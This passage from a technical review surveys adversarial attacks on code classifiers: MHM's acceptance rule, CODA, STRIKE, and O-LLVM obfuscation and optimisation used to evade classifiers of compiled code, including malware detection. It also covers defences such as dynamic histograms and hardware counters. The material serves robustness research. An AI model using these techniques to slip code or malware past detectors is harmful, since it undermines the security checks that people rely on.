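The third entry is the largest, so DAMP tries `ttypes`. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but a renaming replaces the whole name, so DAMP must run the model to check whether the new name works. If it doesn't, DAMP can try the names with the next-largest entries or repeat the calculation from the new name. Two settings, width and depth, limit how many names it tries at each step and how many steps it takes.

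In one example, code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for a Java sorting method, with 98.54% probability. After DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. When the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` was added to the original method instead, the model predicted `escape` with a probability that rounds to 100%.

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on three models that either named methods or chose the right variable for a gap in the code. DAMP's highest success rates were 89% when it had to cause a specific wrong prediction and 94% when any wrong prediction counted. Both tasks depend on names more directly than problem classification does.

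### MHM, step by step

The first of these attacks aimed at problem classification needs only class probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, call it the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, or MHM. It starts from a program that the classifier labels correctly and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the variables or functions that the program declares, each with equal probability.
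2. Pick a new name at random from a set of candidates, excluding names that the program already declares.
3. Ask the classifier for the probability of the correct label after the renaming, and accept or reject the new name.

If p is the probability of the correct label before the renaming and p′ the probability after it, MHM accepts with probability

```
α = min{1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p)}
```

The formula comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general method for drawing samples from a distribution π when one can calculate only how likely two candidates are relative to each other. The general rule is

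```
α = min{1, π(x′) Q(x | x′) / (π(x) Q(x′ | x))}
```

where x is the current program, x′ is the proposed one, and Q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. Zhang and colleagues make π proportional to 1 − p for valid programs and zero for invalid ones, so that the search spends more time on programs the classifier is likely to get wrong. MHM is about as likely to propose undoing a renaming as to propose the renaming itself, so the two Q terms approximately cancel and leave the simpler formula.

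The paper's pseudocode uses the symbol for the original program in the denominator, but the derivation shows that p must belong to the current program, which may already contain accepted renamings.

Here are three steps on Program A, with invented probabilities for its correct label, "sum".

| Proposed renaming | p before | p after | (1 − p′)/(1 − p) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` to `count` | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20/0.10 = 2 | Accepted, because the ratio is above 1 |
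| `i` to `idx` | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 | Accepted with probability 0.25; a random draw of 0.61 rejects it |
| `n` to `year` | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.65/0.20 = 3.25 | Accepted, because the ratio is above 1 |

In the second step, MHM draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the renaming if the number is below 0.25. With a draw of 0.10, MHM would have accepted the renaming even though it made the classifier more confident in the correct label. Accepting some bad steps helps the search escape from a set of names that no single renaming improves. If "squares" has a probability of 0.50 after the third step, the classifier predicts "squares" and MHM has found an adversarial example.

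The ratio depends on the relative change in 1 − p, so a fall in p from 99.9% to 99.8% has the same effect as a fall from 90% to 80%. MHM can therefore make progress against a very confident classifier if it receives the probabilities to enough decimal places.

### MHM on POJ-104

Zhang and colleagues define a valid adversarial example as a program that obeys the rules of the language, gives the same output as the original on every legal input, and gets a wrong label from the classifier. Their dataset contained the 48,642 POJ-104 programs that passed a C++ parser, with comments and macros removed and all constants replaced by placeholders.

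The researchers attacked two models. The LSTM reads a program one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read so far, while ASTNN splits the syntax tree into statements and encodes each one. On unedited programs, the LSTM was 92.9% accurate and ASTNN was 98.2% accurate. They drew 1,000 correctly classified test programs for each model. For comparison, they also ran a genetic attack from natural language processing, which swaps words without regard to the rules of C.

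| Attack | Model | Programs that misled the model (%) | Valid share of those (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | LSTM | 92.5 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| MHM | LSTM | 71.3 | 100 | 71.3 |
| MHM | ASTNN | 92.1 | 100 | 92.1 |

Without the validity condition, the genetic attack would look stronger than MHM, but most of the genetic attack's output didn't compile. The researchers could not use it on ASTNN, which requires code that parses.

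ASTNN was more accurate than the LSTM on unedited programs but less accurate under attack. Accuracy under attack was about 27% for the LSTM and 8% for ASTNN, calculated by multiplying each model's accuracy on unedited programs by the share of attacks that failed.

One of the published examples suggests why names matter on this benchmark. A student used the name `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number" written in Latin letters, in a program about primes. When MHM changed the name to `maxindex`, the classifier mislabeled the program. The original name was a good clue to which exercise the program solved, and the model had apparently learned to rely on it.

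The validity of MHM's examples is less certain than the 100% suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that all of them compiled and gave the same results as the originals on test cases, but POJ-104 comes without test inputs and the paper does not describe the ones they used. The renaming rule also excludes names that the program declares, but not names like `printf`, which Program A calls without declaring. Renaming `total` to `printf` would stop the program from compiling. The reported compilation results suggest that the tool avoided such names, perhaps through a check that the paper leaves out.

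### CARROT: gradients, dead code and a robustness score

Some of the same researchers followed MHM with CARROT in 2022. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) write in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* that CARROT can insert dead code as well as rename identifiers, and that it replaces MHM's random choices with hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. CARROT uses the model's predictions to check whether a change worked and the model's gradients to choose which changes to try, so it needs white-box access, which MHM does not.

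CARROT also includes a robustness score that approximates worst-case performance by running the attack. For a classifier, this amounts to counting a program as correct only if the model labels the original correctly and the attack then fails:

```
estimated worst-case accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)
```

Unlike the attack success rate, this score accounts for the programs the model got wrong before any edit, but it is still an upper estimate.

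Tian and colleagues ran the CARROT attack against fine-tuned transformers on POJ-104. It caused misclassifications on 44.15% of the programs that CodeBERT had classified correctly and 42.76% of those that GraphCodeBERT had. Accuracy on the unedited programs was 98.18% for CodeBERT and 98.66% for GraphCodeBERT, so their estimated worst-case accuracy is about 55% and 56%, respectively.

### ALERT: names that fit the context

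Random names and inserted dead code can look odd to a reader. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) designed ALERT to avoid this in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. According to the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), ALERT uses CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are trained to fill in missing tokens, to generate plausible replacements for each variable name. It then searches for a combination of these names that causes the target model to make an error, using only that model's outputs.

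ALERT misled CodeBERT in 53.62% of cases for vulnerability prediction, 27.79% for clone detection and 35.78% for identifying a program's author. Participants in a user study confirmed that its substitute names can produce natural-looking examples.

ALERT did much worse on problem classification. In Tian and colleagues' comparison on POJ-104, it turned only 10.04% of CodeBERT's correct predictions and 11.22% of GraphCodeBERT's into errors. A lower rate is expected because ALERT cannot insert code and has fewer names to choose from than CARROT. Testing CodeBERT with ALERT alone would give an estimated worst-case accuracy of 88%. Tests with CARROT, which allows dead code and less natural names, had already shown that the true figure was no higher than 55%.

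### CODA: borrowing from another class

Tian and colleagues' attack, CODA, narrows the search by looking at programs from the class the model is most likely to confuse with the correct one. Suppose the model gives a sorting program a 96.5% probability of being "sort", and "palindrome" is the next most likely class. CODA then looks for sorting programs that resemble palindrome programs in every way that doesn't affect behaviour.

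It first takes up to 256 training programs that belong to the second class and that the model labels correctly. It hides their variable names, converts the programs into vectors with CodeBERT, and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack as reference programs.

CODA next changes the program's structure to match the reference programs. It has 20 rules for loops, branches, arithmetic and constants, such as turning `for` into `while` or `i += 1` into `i = i + 1`. It applies each rule at random, in proportion to how common the resulting form is in the reference programs. If they contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop in the program with probability 30/40. It produces 64 versions this way and keeps the one closest to the reference programs.

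Finally, it replaces the program's variable names with names from the reference programs. It starts with the pairs closest in meaning, so that the most natural changes come first, and checks after each change whether the model has made an error.

In the paper's main example, CODA changes a bubble sort to resemble a palindrome checker by replacing its `for` loops with `while` loops and the names `a` and `n` with `t` and `len`. The model then labels the bubble sort "palindrome" with a probability of 90.88%. CARROT and ALERT both failed to mislead the model on this program.

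The table shows all three attacks on POJ-104. The last two columns apply the formula for estimated worst-case accuracy to Tian and colleagues' results.

| Attack | Success on CodeBERT (%) | Success on GraphCodeBERT (%) | Accuracy left, CodeBERT (%) | Accuracy left, GraphCodeBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 10.04 | 11.22 | 88.3 | 87.6 |
| CARROT | 44.15 | 42.76 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| CODA | 56.74 | 57.44 | 42.5 | 42.0 |

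CODA was also faster, taking about 40 hours to attack both models on five tasks, compared with 159 for CARROT and 199 for ALERT. It needs few queries because it uses the model mainly to check whether an attempt has worked, not to compare candidates. After the first query, which identifies the second most likely class, CODA would need only predicted labels, so hiding a classifier's probabilities would give only limited protection.

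Four people rated how natural the edited programs were on a scale from 1 to 5. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, and CARROT averaged 2.9.

One of CODA's rules can change what a program does. It splits `if (A) ... else if (B) ...` into two separate `if` statements, the second with the condition `!A && B`. This fails if the first branch changes a variable that the conditions use:

```c
// Before
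if (x > 0) { x = 0; } else if (x == 0) { x = 5; }

// After
if (x > 0) { x = 0; }
if (!(x > 0) && x == 0) { x = 5; }
```

If x starts at 3, the original sets it to 0 and stops. The edited version sets it to 0, which makes the second condition true, and then sets it to 5. Tian and colleagues report no test runs of the edited programs, so it is unclear how many of CODA's successes involve such errors. Most are probably unaffected, because CODA still succeeded in 62.7% of cases on CodeBERT, averaged over the five tasks, without any structural edits. The full version succeeded in 73.0%, and a version without renaming in 35.1%.

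### STRIKE: structural edits from a language model

CODA can only use structures that someone has written a rule for. STRIKE (Duan et al., September 2026) instead has a language model write the structural edits for each program. The main experiments used OpenChat-3.5, a small open model.

STRIKE divides the program into blocks and prompts a language model for three kinds of edit in turn. The first inserts one to four lines that have no effect and look like a programmer's temporary checks. The second rewrites a loop or a branch in another form, and the third reorders independent statements. The language model writes ten versions of each block. STRIKE discards those that do not parse, keeps the five most similar to the original, and tries combinations of edits to different blocks. It keeps the combination that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label.

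If the model is still right after all three kinds of edit, STRIKE starts renaming variables. It samples 256 other programs, collects all the names from the 32 least similar to the program under attack, and, for each existing name, keeps the 30 closest candidates. At each step, it tests every candidate for every variable it has not yet renamed and makes the most damaging change. It makes this change even if the model becomes more confident in the correct label, but stops after two such steps in a row. MHM also accepts steps that don't help, but it tests only one random name at a time.

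STRIKE's tests covered clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation, but not problem classification. The models under attack were CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, and the success rates below are averages over the three.

| Task | STRIKE's success (%) | Best earlier attack (%) | Queries per program, CodeBERT | Queries per program, CodeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.50 | 24.55 (CODA) | 906 | 932 |
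| Vulnerability detection | 98.54 | 93.32 (CODA) | 1,505 | 1,409 |
| Summarisation | 73.51 | 48.44 (ALERT) | 155 | 241 |

The query counts include only queries to the model under attack. STRIKE also sends about four to five requests per program on average to the language model that writes the edits.

The gain over earlier attacks is clearest in clone detection. For one pair of programs, inserting a few lines of dead code changed CodeBERT's answer after 152 queries. All four earlier attacks in the comparison failed on the same pair, after 674 to 2,783 queries.

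New structural edits help, but most of STRIKE's effectiveness comes from renaming. Averaged over the three tasks, its success rate on CodeBERT fell from 77.0% to 63.0% without the structural edits and to 28.9% without renaming. CODA's results show the same pattern, and these models' sensitivity to names is still their easiest weakness to exploit.

The success rates for vulnerability detection and summarisation are less alarming than they look. The vulnerability detectors had clean accuracies of only 64% to 65% on a yes-or-no task, where guessing would be right about half the time. It is easy to change the answers of a model that has learned so little, in either direction, and STRIKE changed about 99% of CodeBERT's correct answers for both vulnerable and harmless functions. In summarisation, an attack succeeds if it reduces to zero the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap in four-word sequences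 with a reference summary. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the model still wrote a good summary in different words.

### Do STRIKE's edited programs still do the same thing?

Duan and colleagues checked validity more thoroughly than earlier studies. Before counting an attack as successful, they ran automatic checks on the code, such as whether renaming was consistent and dependent statements were still in order. Between 98% and 99.6% of candidates passed for inserted code, reordering and renaming, but only 92.6% passed for rewritten loops and branches. For most of the remaining 7.4%, the checks were inconclusive.

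Duan and colleagues ran programs only for the vulnerability detection dataset. About 88% of the functions could be compiled and run with a reliable result. Of these, 98.4% to 98.8% kept the original outcome after editing. Counting only attacks that kept the outcome lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, to between 96.4% and 97.6%. For a vulnerable function, the same outcome means the same type of failure, a weaker condition than identical output. Duan and colleagues do not claim formal equivalence for any dataset, and for clone detection and summarisation they rely on the automatic checks, similarity scores and human ratings.

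Duan and colleagues identify the dataset as Juliet, a suite of C programs with known flaws. They report 21,854 training functions, 2,732 validation functions and 2,732 test functions, and a clean accuracy of 63.76% for CodeBERT. Tian and colleagues report the same four numbers for a different dataset, taken from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Two datasets are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Because the execution results depend on matching each function to its Juliet source file, this discrepancy needs to be explained before anyone relies on them.

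### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

MHM's published success rate on POJ-104 is 92.1%, far above CODA's 57%, but MHM's high rate may reflect a weaker target model. MHM attacked ASTNN, while CODA attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. *Security of Language Models for Code* reports that ALERT did better than MHM on all three tasks when both were tested on the same transformers.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the target model changes. In Tian and colleagues' results for identifying a program's author, CARROT beat ALERT on CodeBERT (44.4% against 35.8%), but ALERT beat CARROT on GraphCodeBERT (61.5% against 31.7%). *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports a similar effect for its own attack, GraphCodeAttack. In clone detection, its success rate on CodeBERT was 46.9% higher than ALERT's in relative terms, but the two were about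 equal on GraphCodeBERT. The paper suggests that GraphCodeBERT gives more attention to variable names, which makes renaming more effective against it.

The same attack on the same kind of model can also get different results when different researchers run it. Tian and colleagues report that CODA succeeds in 44.65% of cases against CodeBERT in clone detection, compared with STRIKE's 41.98% on a dataset of the same source and size. Yet when Duan and colleagues ran both attacks themselves, STRIKE had the higher success rate on every model and task where they compared the two, so CODA must have scored below 42% in their tests. Results for ALERT vary as well. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, measured an average success rate of 20.32% over three tasks, about half the 39% average of the original paper's three results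 on CodeBERT. Differences in tasks and models may account for part of the gap.

A model's measured robustness also depends on how widely the attack searches. Tian and colleagues varied the number of reference programs CODA borrows from. Averaged over five tasks, its success rate on CodeBERT was 28.1% with one reference program, 61.1% with 16, 73.0% with 64, and 76.4% with 128. The same model would therefore appear far more robust in a test that used only one reference program. The rate was still rising at 128, so even the largest search had not found every error CODA could find.

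A search that uses fewer queries can also succeed less often. When OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote STRIKE's structural edits, the number of queries for vulnerability detection on CodeGPT fell from 1,409 to 332, and the success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. Which version is the better attack depends on how much the attacker needs to limit queries. Zhang and colleagues report the limits they gave the genetic attack but not how many steps they allowed MHM, which makes a fair comparison with later attacks difficult.

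The permitted edits also limit an attack, since renaming always fails against classifiers that never receive the original names. Some later models replace every name with a standard one before processing the code. AdVulCode, another attack covered in *Security of Language Models for Code*, can work against these models, but ALERT cannot.

The models in these studies are also small by the standards of late 2026. The largest that Duan and colleagues attacked, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, has about 1.5 billion weights. In vulnerability detection, STRIKE succeeded on 99.96% of the model's correct answers, but the model's accuracy before the attack was only 61.9%. These results do not show how well a much larger model would resist the same search.

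Results would be easier to compare if papers plotted the accuracy left after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, stated which edits were allowed, and checked every successful example by running it. CodeNet suits this better than POJ-104, the usual target for attacks on problem classifiers, because researchers could use its sample inputs to reject many invalid examples before counting them as successes.

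## Do compiler optimisation and obfuscation defeat program classifiers?

When a compiler translates source code into machine code, its optimiser rewrites the intermediate representation so that the program runs faster or takes up less space. An obfuscator can rewrite it at the same stage to hide what the program does. Neither should change the program's output, but both change the instructions that a classifier of compiled code receives. The same source code may therefore produce very different inputs to the classifier.

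### How an optimiser rewrites a program

By default, Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, keeps every variable in memory. To add `i` to `total` in Program A, the compiled code loads both values, adds them and stores the result. An early optimisation keeps variables in registers instead, which makes most of the loads and stores unnecessary. In 2025, da Silva and colleagues found that this step alone almost halved the size of programs.

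Later compiler steps change a program's structure, and *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (Ren, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes several. The compiler may copy a function's body into the places that call it, unroll a loop, or replace an `if` with arithmetic that needs no jump. It usually turns a `switch` into a table of addresses, but if the case numbers are far apart, it uses a binary search, which adds branches.

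Compiler optimisation can remove a loop entirely. In 2026, da Silva and colleagues measured an optimised C program whose source code adds up 100 million numbers in a loop. It executed fewer than 800,000 instructions, so the compiler must have found the sum without looping. Clang can also replace the loop in Program A with a formula similar to the one in Program B. This helps a classifier that always receives optimised code, because two different solutions become alike, but it hurts one that learned from unoptimised code to recognise the sum exercise by its loop.

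The choice of compiler matters too. In *VEXIR2Vec*, VenkataKeerthy, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compiled the same set of file-searching tools with GCC and Clang. GCC produced the instruction `endbr64` 4,682 times and Clang 71 times.

### Three obfuscations and their effect on instruction counts

Obfuscator-LLVM, or O-LLVM, is a modified version of LLVM that offers three edits.

Instruction substitution replaces a calculation with a longer one that gives the same result. For example, `b + c` might become `b + r + c - r`, where r is an arbitrary number.

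Control-flow flattening cuts the program into blocks and puts them all inside one loop. A new variable determines which block runs next. Here is Program A after flattening, written as C for readability.

```c
int n, total = 0, i = 1, next = 1;
scanf("%d", &n);
while (next != 0) {
    switch (next) {
    case 1: next = (i <= n) ? 2 : 3; break;
    case 2: total = total + i; i++; next = 1; break;
    case 3: printf("%d\n", total); next = 0; break;
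    }
}
```

The calculations are the same as before, but the original loop is no longer visible in the structure.

Bogus control flow adds branches that lead to code that never runs. Each branch depends on a condition that is always false, but the optimiser fails to detect this. One such condition is that x(x + 1) is odd, which is impossible because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

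These edits change the counts in an opcode histogram. The table shows the LLVM instructions in Program A's loop, counted by hand, and a real tool's output may differ by a few instructions. In the last row, the bogus branch leads to a copy of the line that updates `total`.

| Version of the loop | Load | Store | Add | Subtract | Compare | Jump | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
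| Variables in registers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Instruction substitution | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Control-flow flattening | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| One bogus branch | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Control-flow flattening adds a few bookkeeping instructions to each block, so it changes opcode proportions less when blocks are long. Bogus control flow can change them much more, because the code it adds never runs and so can contain any instructions. *Metamorphic Virus Variants Classification Using Opcode Frequency Histogram* (2011), an early use of opcode histograms on viruses that rewrite themselves, warned that instruction substitution and junk code could defeat the method.

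### The four games

Damásio and colleagues set up four experiments, which they call games, between a classifier and an "evader" that edits the test programs.

| Game | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unedited | Unedited |
| 1 | Unedited | Edited |
| 2 | Edited | Edited in the same way |
| 3 | Optimised | Edited, then optimised |

Game 0 measures clean accuracy, and Game 1 measures how much an unfamiliar edit reduces it. Accuracy may fall because the edit destroyed the information that distinguishes the classes, or because the classifier was not trained on code in this form. Game 2 helps to separate these causes by training the classifier on edited programs. If accuracy recovers, the information was still there. Game 3 tests a defence for someone who doesn't know which edit to expect but can run every program through an optimiser first.

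The games use POJ-104, with 375 training programs and 125 test programs from each of the 104 classes (39,000 and 13,000 in total). The researchers tested eight fixed ways of editing the programs: O-LLVM's three edits separately and together, Clang's highest standard optimisation level (`-O3`), and three mixtures of 15 source-level edits, such as replacing `for` with `while`.

The researchers compared nine representations of LLVM code using a neural network adapted slightly for each type of input, on only 32 of the classes to limit running time. They then compared six models on all 104 classes, using opcode histograms because the other representations did not suit every model. lac-dcc's *Yali*, the public code for these experiments, has separate settings for the training and test programs, so other researchers can set up new games.

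### Can instruction counts compete with neural networks?

The best of the six models was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the histogram, such as "Are there more than three multiplications?", to arrive at a class. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the programs, and each test is usually chosen from a random selection of the counts. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the forest predicts the class that the most trees predict. Unlike a linear classifier, a tree can express a rule such as "exactly two multiplications" by applying two tests in a row.

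The random forest, using counts of 63 kinds of instruction, classified 80.0% of unedited programs correctly. Two neural networks were within one percentage point of that. In the comparison of representations, a graph with a separate histogram for each block of code had the best result, 85.4%. The single histogram and three more elaborate representations averaged about 81% to 82%, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

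Damásio and colleagues conclude that recent representations and neural networks had no substantial advantage over histograms and random forests. This holds for the models they trained, but other neural models do much better on POJ-104. Mou and colleagues' tree-based network reached 94.0% accuracy in 2016. Higgins and Alvarez got an error rate of 2.33% using LLM Compiler's internal vectors for compiled code, without using the source. A histogram is a useful baseline that needs little compute, but it discards information that better models can use.

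### What happens when the programs change

In Game 1, almost every obfuscation lowered the models' accuracy, and `-O3` lowered it about as much as obfuscation did. `-O3` and the combination of all O-LLVM edits moved the histograms furthest from the originals. Flattening alone and substitution alone had almost no effect on the random forest. According to Damásio and colleagues, flattening barely changes the counts, and substitution roughly preserves their proportions. None of the nine representations compared on 32 classes exceeded 20% accuracy against the full O-LLVM combination.

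Optimisation is a more convenient way to disguise a program than obfuscation because it also makes the program faster. In a test, O-LLVM obfuscation made 16 small programs 8.3 times slower on average than unoptimised code, while `-O3` made them 2.3 times faster. The optimised versions were therefore about 19 times as fast as the obfuscated ones. The paper's introduction says about 60 times, which doesn't match these averages.

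A single optimisation level is also a limited test. Ren and colleagues found that `-O3` turns on fewer than 48% of the available options, yet all 47 papers they surveyed on comparing compiled programs had tested only the standard levels. They searched for combinations of options that changed the compiled code as much as possible, which took between 279 and 1,881 compilations. The resulting code differed from the original even more than O-LLVM's output did. Malware authors already use non-standard optimisation settings, which produced up to 42% of the variants of Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices, over a year of monitoring. Antivirus programs detected these variants less often.

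In Game 2, accuracy returned almost to its original level. On the 32 classes, the histogram and the graph of block histograms both scored about 76% on fully obfuscated programs after training on such programs. Most of the information therefore survives obfuscation, and the classifiers failed in Game 1 mainly because they had not been trained on obfuscated programs. But the defender has to know which edits to train on, and a separate experiment suggests that identifying the obfuscator is difficult. *How could Neural Networks understand Programs?* (2021) describes compiling each training program eight times with different options to prepare for optimisation when the exact settings are unknown.

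Game 3 had mixed results. The source-level edits became ineffective because a `for` loop and the equivalent `while` loop compile to much the same instructions. One of the three mixtures had no effect even in Game 1, because LLVM had already undone it when converting the code to register form.

The optimiser did not remove bogus control flow, which is designed to resist optimisation. Flattening did little harm to classification without optimisation, but flattened programs became harder to classify once they were optimised. The optimiser changed their mix of instructions substantially, and the classifier had been trained only on ordinary optimised programs.

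An optimiser can undo part of a substitution. In an example from Damásio and colleagues, substitution rewrites a single addition so that it also adds and subtracts r, a random number returned by `rand()`. Clang restores the single addition because adding and subtracting r cancel out, but it keeps the call to `rand()` because the call affects later random numbers.

A defender can also write an optimiser specifically for classification. VenkataKeerthy and colleagues apply simplification rules from compilers to short stretches of code, for example replacing variables with their known values. Because each stretch is simplified in isolation, the result sometimes behaves differently from the original program. Such errors would be unacceptable in a compiler, but here nobody runs the simplified code, which only has to make similar programs look more alike. In tests on obfuscated programs, the full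 system's F1 score for matching functions was 60% higher than that of the nearest competitor. The rules are only one part of that system, so the improvement can't all be attributed to them.

### Counting the instructions that run

Code that never runs can mislead a classifier only if the classifier counts it. In 2025, da Silva and colleagues therefore compared classifiers that use three kinds of instruction histogram. A static histogram counts all the instructions in a program's code, whether or not they run. A dynamic histogram counts an instruction every time it executes, while a hybrid histogram counts each executed instruction only once.

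Their example is a short program that computes the factorial of `a`:

```c
int f = 1;
while (a > 1) {
    f = f * a;
    a = a - 1;
}
```

The table counts its machine instructions, leaving out padding.

| Instruction | Static | Hybrid, a = 3 | Dynamic, a = 3 | Dynamic, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Compare | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Multiply | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
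| Jump | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Return | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an obfuscator added a bogus block with ten multiplications, the static count of multiplications would rise to 11 and the other multiplication counts would stay the same. The instructions that test the always-false condition would still appear in every column, because they run.

The researchers used 100 classes from their collection of runnable programs and trained a random forest on each kind of histogram. The table gives accuracy in percent. For every column except the last, they trained the classifiers on unobfuscated programs.

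| Histogram | No obfuscation | Bogus control flow | Flattening | Substitution | All three | All three, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, LLVM instructions | 93–95 | 25 | 77 | 75 | 14 | 69 |
| Hybrid, machine instructions | 96–97 | 52 | 60 | 90 | 22 | 86 |
| Dynamic, machine instructions | 97–98 | 65 | 65 | 92 | 30 | 89 |

Running the programs improved accuracy only slightly on unobfuscated code, but greatly on code with bogus control flow. With all three obfuscations, the dynamic classifier was more than twice as accurate as the static one, but it still misclassified 70% of the programs.

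Flattening was the exception, with the static classifier ahead by 12 points. Da Silva and colleagues suggest this is because LLVM represents a `switch` as one instruction, while machine code uses a jump through a table of addresses. The extra code that chooses the next block also runs repeatedly, so it adds more to a dynamic count than to a static one.

The static classifier in this comparison also uses a different instruction language from the other two, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of running the program. In the 2026 study by da Silva and colleagues, static counts of machine instructions gave an accuracy of roughly 20% to 30% under all three obfuscations, compared with about 35% for executed instructions. The advantage from execution alone may therefore be smaller than the factor of two.

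### What running a program requires

A dynamic classifier needs a program that runs, a suitable input, and a safe place to run code that may be malicious. It observes only the parts of the program that the input reaches, as the last column of the factorial table shows. This is a serious limitation for malware because some malicious programs activate their harmful code only under specific conditions, as Böke and Torka (2025) note in *Digital Camouflage*.

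The choice of input may also make the benchmark too easy. Each class in the 2025 collection has its own single input, so the counts may reveal something about the input, such as its length, as well as about the program. A user with an unknown program wouldn't know which class's input to give it.

da Silva and colleagues did check whether program size gave the answer away. A classifier that used only the total number of instructions was at most 12% accurate on 32 classes, where guessing would give 3%. This rules out the simplest shortcut, but individual counts could still depend on the input. A stricter test would run each program on the inputs of all the classes.

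Counting executed instructions is also slow, because a monitoring tool has to track the program as it runs. Building the histograms this way took about 70 times as long as counting the machine instructions without running the program. Including compilation time reduces the gap to a factor of four, but someone who receives a finished executable doesn't need to compile it, so for them the gap would be closer to 70.

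### Hardware counters

Processors have built-in counters for events such as memory accesses, wrongly predicted branches and clock cycles. Reading them before and after a run adds much less overhead than tracking every instruction. In 2026, da Silva and colleagues used 15 counters available on both Intel and AMD processors as input to a random forest. They trained it on 80 programs from each of 32 classes and tested it on 20 others from each class.

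Without obfuscation, accuracy was 83% to 86% with the counters and 91% to 95% with executed-instruction counts. With all three obfuscations, it fell to 45% to 50% with the counters and about 35% with instruction counts. After training on obfuscated programs, accuracy was about 80% with the counters and 86% with instruction counts. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 results, which involved more classes and more programs per class.

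Memory-related counters seem to explain much of the resistance to obfuscation. On one AMD machine, including the page-fault counter improved accuracy under all three obfuscations by 11.5 points. A page fault occurs when a program needs a section of memory that isn't ready for use. Including the cache counters improved accuracy by 8.7 points, while including the instruction and cycle counts lowered it by 13.6 points. This is likely because obfuscation makes a program execute many more instructions but doesn't change the data it works on. But memory use also depends on the input, so the concern about class-specific inputs applies here too.

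The total running time of the 3,200 programs rose from 447 to 495 seconds (11%) on one machine and from 526 to 596 seconds (13%) on another, or only 15 to 22 milliseconds per program. The added time was roughly constant, so it should matter less for programs that run longer. The tool that monitors executed instructions made programs more than 30 times slower on average.

Counters have practical drawbacks. Their values vary between runs, typically by about 2%, though one counter varied by 13%. Some computers restrict access to them. The method classifies whole programs rather than individual functions, because short functions may not produce enough events to measure.

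The researchers also tried matching programs without a trained classifier. They drew two solutions to each of 32 problems and paired programs whose counts or counter readings were closest. This worked fairly well when they compiled all the programs the same way. When the compiler settings differed or one side was obfuscated, every method's accuracy fell sharply, often almost to chance.

### Other models of compiled code

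Results for one compiler-level edit may be a poor guide to results for another. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six neural models that judge whether two compiled functions do the same thing. The researchers applied eight types of edit to 620 programs, which gave 9,565 edited versions, and measured each model's recall.

The model BinShot reads instructions in order but receives no graph of the jumps between code blocks. Rearranging the blocks in memory reduced its recall from 0.972 to 0.036. The recall of Genius, which uses such a graph, fell only from 0.952 to 0.907. Control-flow flattening reversed the ranking. It reduced Genius's recall to 0.279, while BinShot was relatively robust. Instruction substitution had almost no effect on Genius. A benchmark that used only one of these edits could therefore rank either model far above the other, depending on the edit.

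There is less evidence for general language models. Böke and Torka asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to identify vulnerable C functions before and after obfuscation with O-LLVM, and the models often failed on the obfuscated versions. The test used only 40 functions, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### A small check on real malware

Damásio and colleagues also tried their method on 48 versions of Mirai and 48 harmless C files of similar size. They produced seven variants of every program: one unoptimised, three at different optimisation levels, and three with O-LLVM's edits applied separately. They trained classifiers on 36 programs of each kind and tested them on the other 12 of each. A random forest trained on all seven variants misclassified only one of the 168 test files.

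This agrees with the Game 2 results, since the training set included every kind of edit in the test. It is weak evidence about malware in general, because the test had only two classes and all the malicious files were versions of one program, so some test files may have closely resembled training files. The random forest beat the best antivirus program in the comparison, but it only had to distinguish Mirai from a small set of ordinary programs, while antivirus programs have to recognise thousands of threats.

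## Can training make a classifier robust to edits?

Training on edited programs usually makes a classifier more robust to the same edits. In Damásio and colleagues' Game 2, for example, classifiers regained almost all their accuracy on obfuscated programs after training on programs obfuscated the same way. It is less clear whether the benefit extends to other edits, and few studies have tested this.

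### Adding edited copies to the training set

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds edited copies of training programs with their original labels. If x is Program A, y is the label "sum", and x′ is Program A with its variables renamed, the loss for the pair is

```
L(x, y) + L(x′, y)
```

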